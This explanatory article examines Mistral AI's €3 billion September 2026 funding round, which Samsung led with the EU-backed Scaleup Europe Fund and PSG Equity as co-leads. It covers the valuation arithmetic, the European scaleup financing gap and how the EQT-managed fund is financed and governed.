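# The Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads of Mistral's €3 billion round, September 2026

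## The September 2026 round and who was in it

Mistral AI is a French company that builds AI models and sells them, along with computing power and engineering help, to businesses and governments. On 8 September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of chips and consumer electronics, led the round. The co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund, a new fund that includes EU money and is managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, and PSG Equity, a US investment firm that already owned Mistral shares. Mistral called the round the largest equity fundraising completed by a European technology firm in its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

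Three other investors bought Mistral shares for the first time: the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts that the asset manager BlackRock runs for clients, and the state of Luxembourg. Seventeen existing shareholders bought more. They included ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, which had led the previous round; the chip designer Nvidia; the US venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), General Catalyst and Lightspeed; the French public investment bank Bpifrance; and BNP Paribas. The others were DST Global, Index Ventures, Eurazeo, Carmignac, Belfius, Headline, Hillspire, Korelya Capital, Salesforce Ventures and the Solar fund of the London firm Phoenix Court.

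Several of these investors also do business with Mistral. ASML is a customer and Nvidia a supplier. Luxembourg's government had signed a partnership with the company more than a year earlier that included new Mistral offices in the country (Government of Luxembourg, *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership*, 2025). Samsung's investment came with a commercial agreement. On 9 September, during a state summit between France and South Korea in Paris, Samsung (2026) announced that it would use Mistral's models in designing and manufacturing its chips, and would run the models on its own premises to keep sensitive data in-house. It called its shareholding a "strategic equity stake".

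Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, but it did not take part in the round, Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Microsoft's investment in Mistral dates from early 2024, when it put in €15 million on terms that converted the money into shares at the next round, according to SiliconANGLE's *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation* (2024).

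### The company

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other two came from Meta. The company became known for its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A bank or a ministry can run these models on its own machines and adapt them to its own data, whereas the most advanced models of OpenAI and Anthropic run on servers that the customer does not control.

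More recently Mistral has moved into computing infrastructure, with one data centre running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) put the company's spending on such sites at €4 billion. EQT's note on the investment (Lepke, Braun and colleagues) gave the target as a gigawatt of capacity in Europe over the next few years. The New York Times, in a report that Oman Observer also ran as *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (2026), described this as a change of strategy by a company that had found it harder to keep pace with much richer rivals. The new money is meant to pay for research, chips, buildings, and sales staff in markets such as India and the United States.

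Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that it was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue is the income from subscriptions and running contracts at a given moment, projected over twelve months. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives a different target of €1 billion of revenue for the 2026 financial year. That would be much more ambitious, because $1 billion was only about €860 million at the time and a fast-growing company's annualised figure in December is well above what it has earned since January. Bergqvist's figure is safer to use because it comes directly from the finance chief. On that figure, investors paid about 24 times the annual recurring revenue that Mistral hopes to reach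 by December.

### How a funding round works

A private company's shares are not listed on a stock exchange. When it needs a large sum, it holds a funding round, in which it agrees on a price with a group of investors and sells them new shares. The first round is usually called the seed round, and later ones get letters, starting with A, so Mistral's Series D was its fifth.

Twenty-three investors cannot all negotiate the price of a round, so a lead investor negotiates the valuation and terms, and usually puts in the largest sum. The others then decide whether to join on those terms. Co-leads share the role, but how much negotiating each does varies from deal to deal, and outsiders can seldom tell.

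The valuation reported in headlines is normally the post-money valuation, which is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares after the new ones are issued. It includes the cash just raised. The pre-money valuation excludes that cash and is what the investors judged the company to be worth before they invested.

Mistral has raised five funding rounds in a little over three years. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised it since its founding, listed the dates and sums of the earlier rounds. The valuations for the first two come from Invezz (2025), the third from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024), and the fourth from Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

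| Round | Date | Sum raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | $260 million |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | $2 billion |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | more than €21 billion |

The sums add up to just under €5.8 billion, more than half of it from the last round. Most, but not all, of the money bought shares. Chowdhry (2024) reported in *Mistral AI* that equity was believed to make up nearly 80% of the Series B. Mistral has also borrowed separately from banks. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* mentions an $830 million loan from seven banks for the data centre near Paris, which is not part of the €3 billion.

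In Mistral's Series C, a single industrial company, ASML, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion, about three quarters, and became the main shareholder with about 11%, according to Reuters' *ASML becomes biggest Mistral investor in boost to Europe's AI ambitions* (2025). The Series D funding appears, from public information, to have been spread more widely among investors.

### What the valuation means

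Take the round figure of €21 billion. The new investors' share of the company is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation:

€3 billion ÷ €21 billion = 14.3%

Subtracting the €3 billion raised from the €21 billion post-money valuation gives a pre-money valuation of €18 billion. Dividing ASML's €1.3 billion purchase a year earlier by the €11.7 billion post-money valuation at that time gives 11.1%, which matches the stake Reuters reported.

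Press reports mostly wrote that Mistral's valuation had nearly doubled in a year. On the headline figures that is fair enough: €21 billion is about 80% more than €11.7 billion. But part of the increase is simply the new cash. A company worth €18 billion that receives €3 billion is worth €21 billion the next morning, without anyone having changed their mind about its business. For somebody who already held shares in September 2025, the comparison that counts is between the value of the whole company just after that round and its value just before this one:

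€18 billion ÷ €11.7 billion = 1.54

ASML's €1.3 billion of shares had become worth about €2 billion, a gain of about 54%. Its stake would have shrunk from 11.1% to about 9.5% if it had bought no more shares. It did buy more, but the amount is not public.

These figures assume that all €3 billion bought newly created shares and that Mistral created no other shares between the two rounds, for instance for its staff. In large rounds, early shareholders and employees sometimes sell some of their own shares to the incoming investors, and that money doesn't go to the company. If €500 million had been spent on existing shares, the company would have received only €2.5 billion, the pre-money valuation would be €18.5 billion, and the gain for existing holdings would be 58%. If Mistral had created 3% more shares between the rounds, the gain per share would be about 49%. Mistral gave no share count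 in its announcement, so the 54% is an estimate, probably accurate to within several percentage points.

Mensch told the radio station France Inter that the valuation was €21.3 billion, according to Journal du Net. At that figure, the new investors hold 14.1% of Mistral, the headline valuation has risen 82% and existing holdings have gained 56%.

### Who led

Accounts differ on who led the round. Mistral named Samsung as the lead, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG as co-leads. Landauro and Howcroft wrote that the three led it jointly. Lepke and colleagues wrote that the fund was co-leading "together with Samsung" and did not mention PSG.

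Two law firms on the deal appear to back Mistral's version. Orrick acted for the company, while Latham & Watkins acted for two of the investors and published its own notice, *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €3 Billion Series* (2026). But both firms repeated Mistral's sentence word for word, so they add little evidence. Samsung's own statement is better evidence, because Samsung wrote there that it had led the round, without naming a partner. Press coverage from the summer also supports Mistral's version. Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*, which relayed a Financial Times story of 22 July, described Samsung as the investor with a large sum and EQT's fund as in talks to back the round.

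Samsung probably ranked first among the three leads. EQT's note does not mention PSG, but that does not contradict this reading, because the note is a marketing text and EQT had no particular reason to advertise another investment firm. Nobody involved has said publicly who negotiated the price, which is of interest because the Scaleup Europe Fund has public money in it. In July, while the fund was still negotiating, there was already talk of a valuation of roughly €20 billion, close to the final figure.

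Landauro and Howcroft wrote for Reuters that Samsung was investing in Mistral for the first time. But SiliconANGLE listed the group's venture capital arm, Samsung Venture Investment, among the backers of the June 2024 Series B. Park (2026), in *French Mistral Valued at 33 Trillion* (the figure is in won), also reported Samsung's earlier investment, and added that money from two other Korean groups, Hanwha and the internet company Naver, had reached Mistral through venture funds. The Reuters statement is correct if "Samsung" means Samsung Electronics buying in its own name. The Samsung group had been a small shareholder for two years, and the Series D made it a large one.

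### Who paid how much

Mistral published the round's total and the names of the twenty-three investors, but not how much each invested. EQT did not give the Scaleup Europe Fund's amount in its note. MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) confirms that Samsung did not disclose its amount either. The only individual figure in circulation comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July that Samsung could invest about €1 billion. That would be a third of the round and a little under 5% of the company. The report described talks, though, and Reuters could not verify it at the time.

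Mensch told France Inter, according to Journal du Net, that Samsung made the largest investment in the round and that European investors supplied half of the money, or €1.5 billion. That half includes contributions from the Scaleup Europe Fund, Luxembourg, ASML, Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and the other Europeans on the list, so the fund put in less than €1.5 billion, and less than Samsung. If Samsung did pay about €1 billion, the other non-European investors together put in only about €500 million. They include BlackRock's clients, Nvidia, the American venture firms and, unless Mistral counts its money as European, PSG.

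## Why the EU set up the Scaleup Europe Fund

European technology companies tend to rely more on investors from outside Europe as they grow. European investors supply 78% of the capital in seed rounds but only 50% in rounds for scaleups, the companies that already have a working business and need large sums to grow. These figures come from research at KfW, Germany's state development bank, cited in *One fund to scale them all?* (2026), a policy brief by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. According to Mensch, half the money in Mistral's Series D came from Europe, the same share as in scaleup rounds overall. The EU set up the Scaleup Europe Fund to put more European capital, some of it public, into such rounds and to have a European investor lead them.

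### The shortage of large European funds

The best-known figure in the debate is that foreign investors lead 82% of scaleup deals in the EU. Fratto, Gatti and colleagues (2024) calculated it in *The scale-up gap*, a study for the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. They used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and defined a scaleup as a company that closed at least one deal between 2013 and 2023 at a post-money valuation between $500 million and $10 billion. That gave them 261 companies in the EU, 248 in San Francisco and 70 in London. They then checked the nationality of the lead or sole investor in the deal that brought each company's valuation to $500 million. The equivalent foreign shares were 80% in London and 14% in San Francisco.

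The 82% covers only deals for which PitchBook had a lead or sole investor on record. Fratto and colleagues also did not define "foreign" for this calculation, and their chart shows investors from a company's own country separately from those elsewhere in the EU. So it is unclear whether a French company with a Dutch lead investor, like Mistral in its Series C, counts as foreign-led. A San Francisco company with a lead investor from New York is domestic on any definition, which makes the American figure look better. London, Europe's most prominent start-up hub, did hardly better than the EU.

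Writers often omit these qualifications. The Jacques Delors Centre wrote in April 2026 that "currently" 82% of all scaleup deals involve a foreign lead, although the data end in 2023 and cover one deal per company. Mistral is not among the 261 companies because Fratto and colleagues downloaded their sample in September 2023, three months before Mistral passed $500 million.

The most likely reason for so many foreign lead investors is that European funds are too small. A fund has to spread its money over enough companies to survive the failures, and one that puts €50 million into each of twenty companies needs €1 billion. Europe has very few funds of that size. *Exploring the investor landscape for venture capital*, by Banu, Derin and colleagues (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, gives newer figures that show a similar overall gap with the United States.

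| Measure | Period | EU | US | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venture capital funds above $1 billion | 2013–2023 | 11 | 137 | Fratto and colleagues |
| Share of the capital raised by venture funds worldwide | 2013–2023 | 5% | 52% | Fratto and colleagues |
| Combined size of venture funds | 2015–2025 | about €150 billion | about €930 billion | Banu and colleagues |
| Later-stage venture investment | year not stated | $21.3 billion | about $133 billion | Jacques Delors Centre |
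| Companies valued below $50 million | 2021–2023 | nearly 7,000 | almost 13,000 | Fratto and colleagues |
| Companies valued at $500 million to $10 billion | 2021–2023 | 178 | 1,496 | Fratto and colleagues |

On these numbers, later-stage investment is about six times higher in the United States. That alone doesn't prove that later rounds are the weak spot, because American venture investment as a whole is also six to eight times higher. A better test is how each side divides its money. Fratto and colleagues cite an estimate, made with a different database, that later-stage deals take 84% of venture money in the United States and 71% in the EU. If total American investment is six times the European total, the gaps at the two stages are:

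Later stage: 6 × 0.84 ÷ 0.71 = 7.1

Early stage: 6 × 0.16 ÷ 0.29 = 3.3

So the later-stage gap is roughly twice as wide as the early-stage one. The gap in company numbers is also wider at the later stage. In the table, the United States has fewer than two small start-ups for each European one, but more than eight scaleups for each European one.

Fratto and colleagues also followed individual companies over time, using only those at least ten years old. In their first five years, companies in the EU, London and San Francisco raised similar amounts on average. After that, San Francisco companies raised more than the others, and by year ten EU companies had raised half as much as those in San Francisco. The difference remained when they controlled for industry, founding year and the business cycle.

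Large funds are scarce partly because of where Europeans keep their savings. EU households hold about 30% of their financial assets in cash and deposits, against 12% in the United States. Pension funds, which make the largest average commitments to venture funds, play a small part in Europe. The public sector already makes up for some of this shortfall. Banu and colleagues found that government bodies make about a third of all commitments to EU venture funds by number, against 4% in the United States. They attribute part of the American lead to 1970s reforms that let pension funds invest in riskier assets. Such reforms take years to show results, which is why the Jacques Delors Centre described the new fund as a bridge.

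### Foreign investors and relocation

Foreign lead investors worry Brussels partly because European companies move abroad. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, examined the problem in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), his report for the European Commission. It found that 40 of the 147 unicorns (start-ups that came to be worth more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. Later documents round this share, 27%, up to "nearly 30%".

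Other estimates are lower. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) cites an estimate, which it attributes to Draghi's report, that about 10% of EU scaleups relocate abroad. Among the 261 companies in the 2024 study, 12% had moved out of the EU and another 3% to a different EU country. These figures can all be right, since unicorns are a smaller and more successful group than scaleups. In about half of the relocations in the 2024 study, the company had opened a second headquarters in another country rather than leaving entirely.

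The companies that moved had relied more on lead investors from outside the EU than those that stayed, and those investors could plausibly have contributed to the moves. Founders benefit from being close to their main investor, who offers advice and introductions, and an investor with a board seat can press for a move. But a company that expects to sell mostly to Americans has good reason to want both an American investor and an American head office, and in that case neither explains the other. *The scale-up gap* also cites an estimate by Weik and Braun (2021) that roughly one in ten early American venture investments leads the European start-up to relocate, which means that about nine in ten do not, even if the estimated effect is entirely causal.

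A group from the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute, collected the relocation data for the 2024 study. Companies typically moved about a year after a funding round, and most often needed another year or two to raise money again. The group concluded that companies may move to meet new investors, but that moving is not directly a condition of funding. Most of the moves came after a Series A or B. A fund that puts about €100 million into mature companies will usually invest after that point, when many of the companies inclined to leave have already left.

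Fratto and colleagues compared EU companies by whether the investor who financed the deal that took them to $500 million came from their own country, elsewhere in the EU or outside it. All three groups raised capital at a similar speed. If a shortage of European money were the only thing holding companies back, those with investors from outside the EU should have raised capital faster. The result isn't conclusive, because foreign investors may have chosen different kinds of companies, but it suggests that something else also slows European companies down.

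Draghi warned that the causality was "likely more complex" than a lack of venture capital, because a fragmented European market gives companies less room to grow and so less reason to raise large sums. Different company law, tax rules and regulators in each country make expansion expensive, while a company that goes to the United States gets one large market. The central bank economists' figures fit this account. More than half of what EU-based venture funds invested between 2015 and 2025 went to companies outside the EU, while American funds sent only about 20% abroad. Some European investors evidently could not find enough to invest in at home, or preferred what they found elsewhere.

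This changes the argument for a European fund but doesn't make the fund pointless. Draghi accepted that fast-growing companies can typically get money from international investors. He argued that local capital would keep more of the benefits of innovation in Europe, such as skilled jobs and know-how that other companies can build on. That argument can hold even if every good company gets funded.

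### From the Draghi report to the 2025 strategy

On its page *Scaleup Europe Fund*, the European Innovation Council, the EU's innovation agency, calls the fund a "direct response" to the Draghi report. That description fits the report's diagnosis but not its remedy. The report's main volume proposed a bigger budget for the European Investment Fund, which invests in venture funds and belongs to the European Investment Bank's group, and a wider mandate for the group to invest alongside others in ventures that need large sums. The Commission instead chose to build a new fund inside the EIC Fund, the Innovation Council's own investment fund.

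The EU already had two instruments close to what it wanted. Through the EIC Fund it could buy shares in companies directly, but only up to €30 million per company. That is a significant part of a €50 million round, but it would have been 1% of Mistral's €3 billion round, too little to lead it. The European Tech Champions Initiative, which the European Investment Bank Group and six member states started in 2023 with €3.85 billion, invests in large private venture funds. This helps create bigger funds, but their managers pick the companies, so the EU has little say over which technologies they back.

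The Commission had asked for another €2.7 billion for the Innovation Council, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the request, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission plans to create fund to help scale-ups compete with China, US*.

On 28 May 2025 the Commission published *The EU Startup and Scaleup Strategy* (2025), which included the plan for a Scaleup Europe Fund. Earlier Commission papers had called it the TechEU Scaleup Fund. The Commission argued that Europe lacked finance for risky, capital-intensive technologies that needed investments above €100 million, and that it risked losing companies it had nurtured and technologies it would depend on. The fund would buy shares directly in companies in strategic sectors, and the first example given was artificial intelligence. It would be part of the EIC Fund, but private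 investors would supply much of the capital and a private firm would run it.

The Commission wanted to start the fund in 2026, but the EU's next seven-year budget begins in 2028. An official told Agence Europe that the fund "cannot wait" until then (*European Commission wants to facilitate access to finance for startups and scaleups*). The public share therefore had to come from money the EU had already budgeted.

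### From €10 billion to €5 billion

Press reports of the strategy put the fund's size at €10 billion or more. The Brussels Times wrote that the Commission proposed "over €10 billion". But the strategy itself contains no such figure, as European Biotechnology pointed out in *EU set to improve investment for biotech start-ups and scale-ups*. The figure came from an unnamed European official who spoke to Reuters, as Jackson (2025) noted in *EU Plan Helps Startups 'Unlock Growth Drivers' to Scale Faster*.

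Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the fund in her State of the Union speech in September 2025. The Commission has since described the speech as the fund's announcement, although the plan had already been public for more than three months.

On 28 October 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, met foundations, pension funds, banks and other investors who declared that they intended to set up the fund with the Commission. By then the target was €5 billion. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the Commission would contribute €1 billion from the Innovation Council's part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Private investors were to add at least €2 billion in the first round of fundraising, with the rest to follow later.

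The Commission has not explained publicly how €10 billion became €5 billion, but the arithmetic offers a likely reason. European Biotechnology had reported in connection with the strategy that private investors would put in about four times as much as the public side. With €1 billion of public money that makes

€1 billion + 4 × €1 billion = €5 billion

A €10 billion fund on the same ratio would have needed €2 billion from the EU, in the last years of a budget that Parliament and the member states had refused to enlarge for this agency. Alternatively, the EU could have kept its contribution at €1 billion and sought €9 billion from private investors for a new fund that did not yet have a manager. Perhaps the official who mentioned €10 billion was also counting on money from the next budget, a possibility the strategy left open. On any of these readings, the available public money limited the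 fund's size, and the size of the financing gap had little to do with the final figure.

### From declaration to legal fund

When the partners met in October, they hoped to make the first investments in spring 2026, according to the Commission statement reproduced in The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund*. They first needed a firm to run the fund, so on 8 December the board of the EIC Fund published its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2025), with deadlines of 19 January 2026 for pre-qualification and 3 February for applications.

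National governments were also working on the problem. In July 2025 the French and German finance ministers commissioned proposals on finance for fast-growing companies. The resulting proposals, *Financing Innovative Ventures in Europe* (2026), came out in January, while the call was still open. The Scaleup Europe Fund was part of this broader push, and the quickest part to set up because it did not require 27 countries to change their pension or company law.

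The timetable slipped by a few months. In early April 2026 the Jacques Delors Centre still expected a manager that month and a start in May. The EIC Fund's board chose EQT on 18 May, and EQT (2026) announced its selection the same day, repeating the €5 billion target. EQT was only the "preferred" manager until it agreed the fund's structure and investment rules with the EIC Fund, and the private investors still needed their own boards to approve their commitments. The Commission presented EQT and the fund at an Innovation Council conference on 3 June. By then, the first investments were not expected until the autumn.

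On 4 August 2026 the Commission adopted the legal documents that established the fund within the EIC Fund, according to *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). From that day EQT could make investment decisions on its own. The €5 billion was still a target, with more fundraising to come, and the Commission expected the first investments "in the coming weeks". Mistral announced its round exactly five weeks later. Judging by press reports from July, EQT had begun negotiating with Mistral before the fund legally existed.

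## How the fund is financed and governed

The European Commission is the largest known investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, with €1 billion, but EQT chooses which companies the fund invests in. The other investors include a Danish state fund, a Dutch pension fund, a German insurer and several foundations, banks and family holding companies. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, joined them in October 2026, after the fund had invested in Mistral.

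### From the EU budget to a company

The Commission's €1 billion comes from Horizon Europe. The European Parliament and the member states set the programme's total budget, and the Commission adopts work programmes that govern how the Innovation Council may spend its part. The work programme that provides for the fund, quoted by Science|Business in May 2026, makes the manager responsible for each investment from finding the company to selling the shares. It also sets the political aim that companies that take the money should keep in Europe most of the value they create.

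The money goes from Horizon Europe to the EIC Fund, a Luxembourg investment fund. Luxembourg law allows one fund to contain several compartments, each with its own investors, assets and debts. EQT manages the Scaleup Europe Fund, a separate compartment with outside investors. Alter Domus, a Luxembourg firm, manages the Innovation Council's ordinary investments. If one of the Scaleup Europe Fund's large companies fails, the Innovation Council's other shareholdings don't have to cover the loss. A pension fund that joins the Scaleup Europe Fund also takes on none of the risk of the Innovation Council's much younger start-ups.

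EQT chooses the fund's investments. When it won the mandate, it proposed two partners, Ted Persson and Victor Englesson, to lead the team that looks for companies, and its former chief executive, Christian Sinding, to chair the investment committee. By July, EQT had identified more than 1,000 possible targets and was closely following more than 125 of them, according to Vestbee's guide for founders, *The €5B Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026).

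Investors in a fund like this normally sign a commitment, a binding promise to pay up to a certain sum, and the manager asks for part of it whenever it needs cash for a purchase or for fees. Each investor pays in proportion to its commitment. If the fund has €2.5 billion of commitments and buys €100 million of shares, the Commission, with its €1 billion commitment, pays €40 million.

| Who | What they decide |
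| --- | --- |
| European Parliament and member states | The size of Horizon Europe |
| European Commission | How much to invest, the fund's public aims, and whether to adopt its legal documents |
| Board of the EIC Fund | Which firm manages the fund, and the agreement with that firm |
| Commission and founding investors | The general structure and the investment framework |
| EQT | Which companies to buy into, at what price, and when to sell |

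The EIC Fund's published Investment Guidelines apply to companies from the agency's older programmes, as ERA Portal Austria's *EC updates EIC Fund Investment Guidelines for EIC Accelerator and STEP Scaleup* (2026) makes clear. EQT has to follow a separate set for the new compartment, the Scaleup Europe Fund. The two sets are easy to confuse, and the Commission updated the EIC Fund's in August 2026, the month it established the new fund.

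### What "equal terms" means

The Commission invests pari passu, or on equal terms with the private investors. Suppose the fund buys €100 million of shares in a company, with €40 million from the Commission and €60 million from the other investors. If EQT later sells the shares for €300 million, the Commission receives €120 million and the others €180 million, before fees. If the shares sell for only €50 million, the Commission gets back €20 million and the others €30 million, so they all lose half of what they invested.

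Governments often offer private investors a better deal than that. A public investor can agree to take the first losses. In the bad case above, the Commission would then lose its entire €40 million and the others only €10 million. A public investor can also cap its own profit and leave the rest to its partners. Either arrangement makes it easier to attract private money, but harder to tell whether private investors believe in the investments or are there for the subsidy.

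By investing on equal terms, the Commission gives up that way of attracting partners. In return, it gets a fair share of any profit, and equal terms help with EU state aid law, which restricts public support for companies. They also provide some evidence that commercial investors consider the fund worth joining without a subsidy. That evidence is limited, because a foundation or a state-owned fund may accept a lower return to support European technology, and a bank may hope to do business with the companies the fund supports. The secretary general of Italy's Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, a founding investor, told Science|Business that the fund was a way to increase the impact of the foundation's activities.

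### What the Commission can and cannot do

The Commission had most of its influence before the fund existed. It decided to create the fund, chose the strategic sectors and worked on the investment framework with the founding investors. Since 4 August 2026 its position has been closer to that of any other large investor in a private fund. The European Innovation Council says the Commission will have representation in the fund's governance "corresponding" to its role as an investor, but that neither it nor the other investors can direct individual investments. So the Commission could not have ordered EQT to buy shares in Mistral and had no vote on the price.

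EQT describes the fund's governance as "market-standard". In most private funds, that means the manager must consult a committee of the larger investors on conflicts of interest and exceptions to the investment rules. Investors can usually also vote to change the fund's terms or, in serious cases, replace the manager. The Commission probably has such rights, but its power depends on the majorities required, which aren't public. If an important change needed two thirds of the votes, weighted by commitment, an investor with more than a third could block it alone. The Commission's €1 billion would exceed a third only if the fund totalled less than €3 billion. At the €5 billion target, it would need other investors' votes to block the change.

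The Commission can also influence EQT informally. It is EQT's largest known client in this fund and could invest more from the next EU budget, so EQT has a commercial reason to consider its preferences. EQT also has a commercial reason not to buy bad companies to please one investor, because it would lose the others, along with its own money and its share of the profits. But many of the more than 100 candidates will look about equally promising, and EQT can favor those it knows the Commission would prefer without being told to.

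### The investors and their sums

Four investors' commitments are public. Novo Holdings, which manages the wealth of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, has put in €500 million, according to Vestbee. The state-owned Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO) committed €200 million in June (Didymus, 2026, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*). ABP, a Dutch pension fund, committed €250 million, a sum made public in October (Didymus, 2026, *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund*). ABP plans to put about €1 billion into European venture capital over three years.

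By early August 2026 the fund had raised about half of its €5 billion target, according to F4 Fund, an investor database. Vestbee reported the same proportion in July. The table shows each investor's share at that size and at the full target, assuming the roughly €2.5 billion raised included ABP's money. It probably did, because ABP had been among the founding investors since 2025.

| Investor | Commitment | Share of a €2.5 billion fund | Share of a €5 billion fund |
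| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | €1 billion | 40% | 20% |
| Novo Holdings | €500 million | 20% | 10% |
| ABP | €250 million | 10% | 5% |
| EIFO | €200 million | 8% | 4% |
| All others | the remainder | 22% | 61% |

On these figures, the other five groups of founding investors had together put in about €550 million by August, or a little over €100 million each on average. They are Allianz, the German insurer; CriteriaCaixa, the holding company of Spain's "la Caixa" foundation; Santander, with its venture capital firm Mouro Capital; the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, with the foundations Compagnia di San Paolo and Cariplo; and Sweden's Wallenberg Investments. EIFO is a state body, although official texts often contrast the Commission with "private" investors. With EIFO's €200 million included, public money made up 48% of the fund at €2.5 billion and would make up 24% at €5 billion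 if no other public investor joined. Temasek, which belongs to Singapore's government, has since added public money from outside Europe.

The start-up news site Sifted had already reported a total of €2.5 billion for the end of 2025, with €1 billion from the EU and €1.5 billion from private founders, according to ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026). Those private commitments can't have been final, because the founders' boards still had to approve them in May, and some of the founders changed. The unchanged total probably means that investors spent the first half of 2026 turning promises into contracts, and it is weak evidence of how much new money the fund could attract.

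EQT expects to raise much more. Vestbee reported that EQT's chief executive, Per Franzén, had told the Financial Times that investor interest had exceeded the firm's expectations, and that Novo Holdings had mentioned a possible upper limit of €6 billion to €7 billion. At that size, the Commission's €1 billion would fall to between 17% and 14% of the fund. In its half-year report, EQT (2026) listed the fund among new strategies that it expected to bring in more than €5 billion each in fee-earning assets. It also said that fundraising would continue into 2027, so the Commission's final share will not be known before then.

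### What happens when new investors join

EQT announced the fund's first investment, in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, on 5 August, one day after the Commission established the fund. EQT co-led ICEYE's €1 billion round (EQT, 2026). The Mistral round followed in September. Investors who join later, as Temasek did in October, enter a fund that already holds investments, so the fund needs a rule for how to treat those investments when new investors join.

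Private funds usually treat investors who join later as if they had joined at the start. Suppose a fund with €2.5 billion of commitments has spent €100 million on one company, including €40 million from the Commission. New investors then bring total commitments to €5 billion. Since they now account for half of the commitments, they pay half of the purchase price, €50 million, generally with interest for the period before they joined. The fund passes this money to the earlier investors. The Commission gets back €20 million, and its share of the investment falls from 40% to 20%. It usually has to keep the returned €20 million available for later purchases.

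Because of the rule, the fund doesn't have to keep separate accounts for every company, with a different group of owners for each. The rule can also benefit late investors. If the company has doubled in value by the time they join, they still buy half of the stake at the old price plus interest. Some funds therefore admit late investors at an updated valuation when an early investment has risen sharply.

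In its Q&A, the European Innovation Council describes a second round of fundraising but not how existing investments will be divided between current and new investors. If the Scaleup Europe Fund follows the usual practice, new investors will take over part of the ICEYE and Mistral stakes, and the Commission's share of both will shrink until fundraising ends in 2027. Otherwise, the Commission will keep about 40% of the early investments and have a smaller share of the later ones. Its commitment stays at €1 billion either way, but in the second case more of that money will depend on the first few companies.

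The second fundraising round is open to investors from outside Europe, provided they share the fund's objectives and the investor base remains strongly European.

### How EQT won the mandate

The European Innovation Council opened the competition for a fund manager in December 2025 as a "private market procedure" rather than a government tender. Applicants needed a record of raising large funds and investing in scaleups, among other conditions. The EIC Fund, which ran the selection, then negotiated with a shortlist. This is roughly how a pension fund would hire a manager, and it left room to bargain over terms. An EU tender, however, usually ends with a public notice that gives the value of the contract.

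Twenty-seven eligible managers competed to run the fund, according to Vestbee. Five were shortlisted: EQT, the Paris investment group Eurazeo, the venture capital firms Atomico and Northzone, and the London growth investor Vitruvian Partners. Bloomberg published the names in the spring, according to PE Insights' *EQT, Eurazeo and Atomico shortlisted to run $5.8bn EU deep-tech fund*. The finalists were EQT and Atomico, a London firm specialising in European technology companies.

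The European Innovation Council gave three criteria for the choice: investment expertise, including experience with scaleups; the ability to raise money; and a dedicated team based in the EU. It later added EQT's European roots and its capacity to run a fund of this size. The official texts contain no scores and no comparison with Atomico, but the ability to raise money probably mattered a lot, because the EIC Fund needed a firm that could raise another €2.5 billion within about a year. In March 2026, EQT managed €269 billion across buyouts, infrastructure, property and technology, and was raising money for more than 20 funds at once. It already knew most of the large institutions that might join.

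ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence, gives the same explanation for Eurazeo's defeat. Eurazeo managed about €36 billion at the end of 2024, roughly a seventh of EQT's total, and observers quoted by Sifted considered the gap decisive. But EQT's size is better evidence that it can raise money than that it can pick technology companies. Most of its money is in businesses such as data centres and waste management, which have little in common with a young AI company. Its relevant experience comes from its venture and growth funds, which are much smaller.

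Eurazeo already owned Mistral shares and bought more in the September round. This would also have been a complication if it had managed the Scaleup Europe Fund, because it would have been spending public money on a company whose rising valuation made its existing stake worth more.

### Fees, profit share and EQT's own money

Fund managers normally charge an annual management fee and keep part of the profit, known as carried interest. The fee is usually a percentage of investors' commitments while the fund is still buying companies, and of the money still invested after that. In private equity, carried interest is typically 20% of the profit, payable only once investors have received their money back with a minimum annual return, often 8%.

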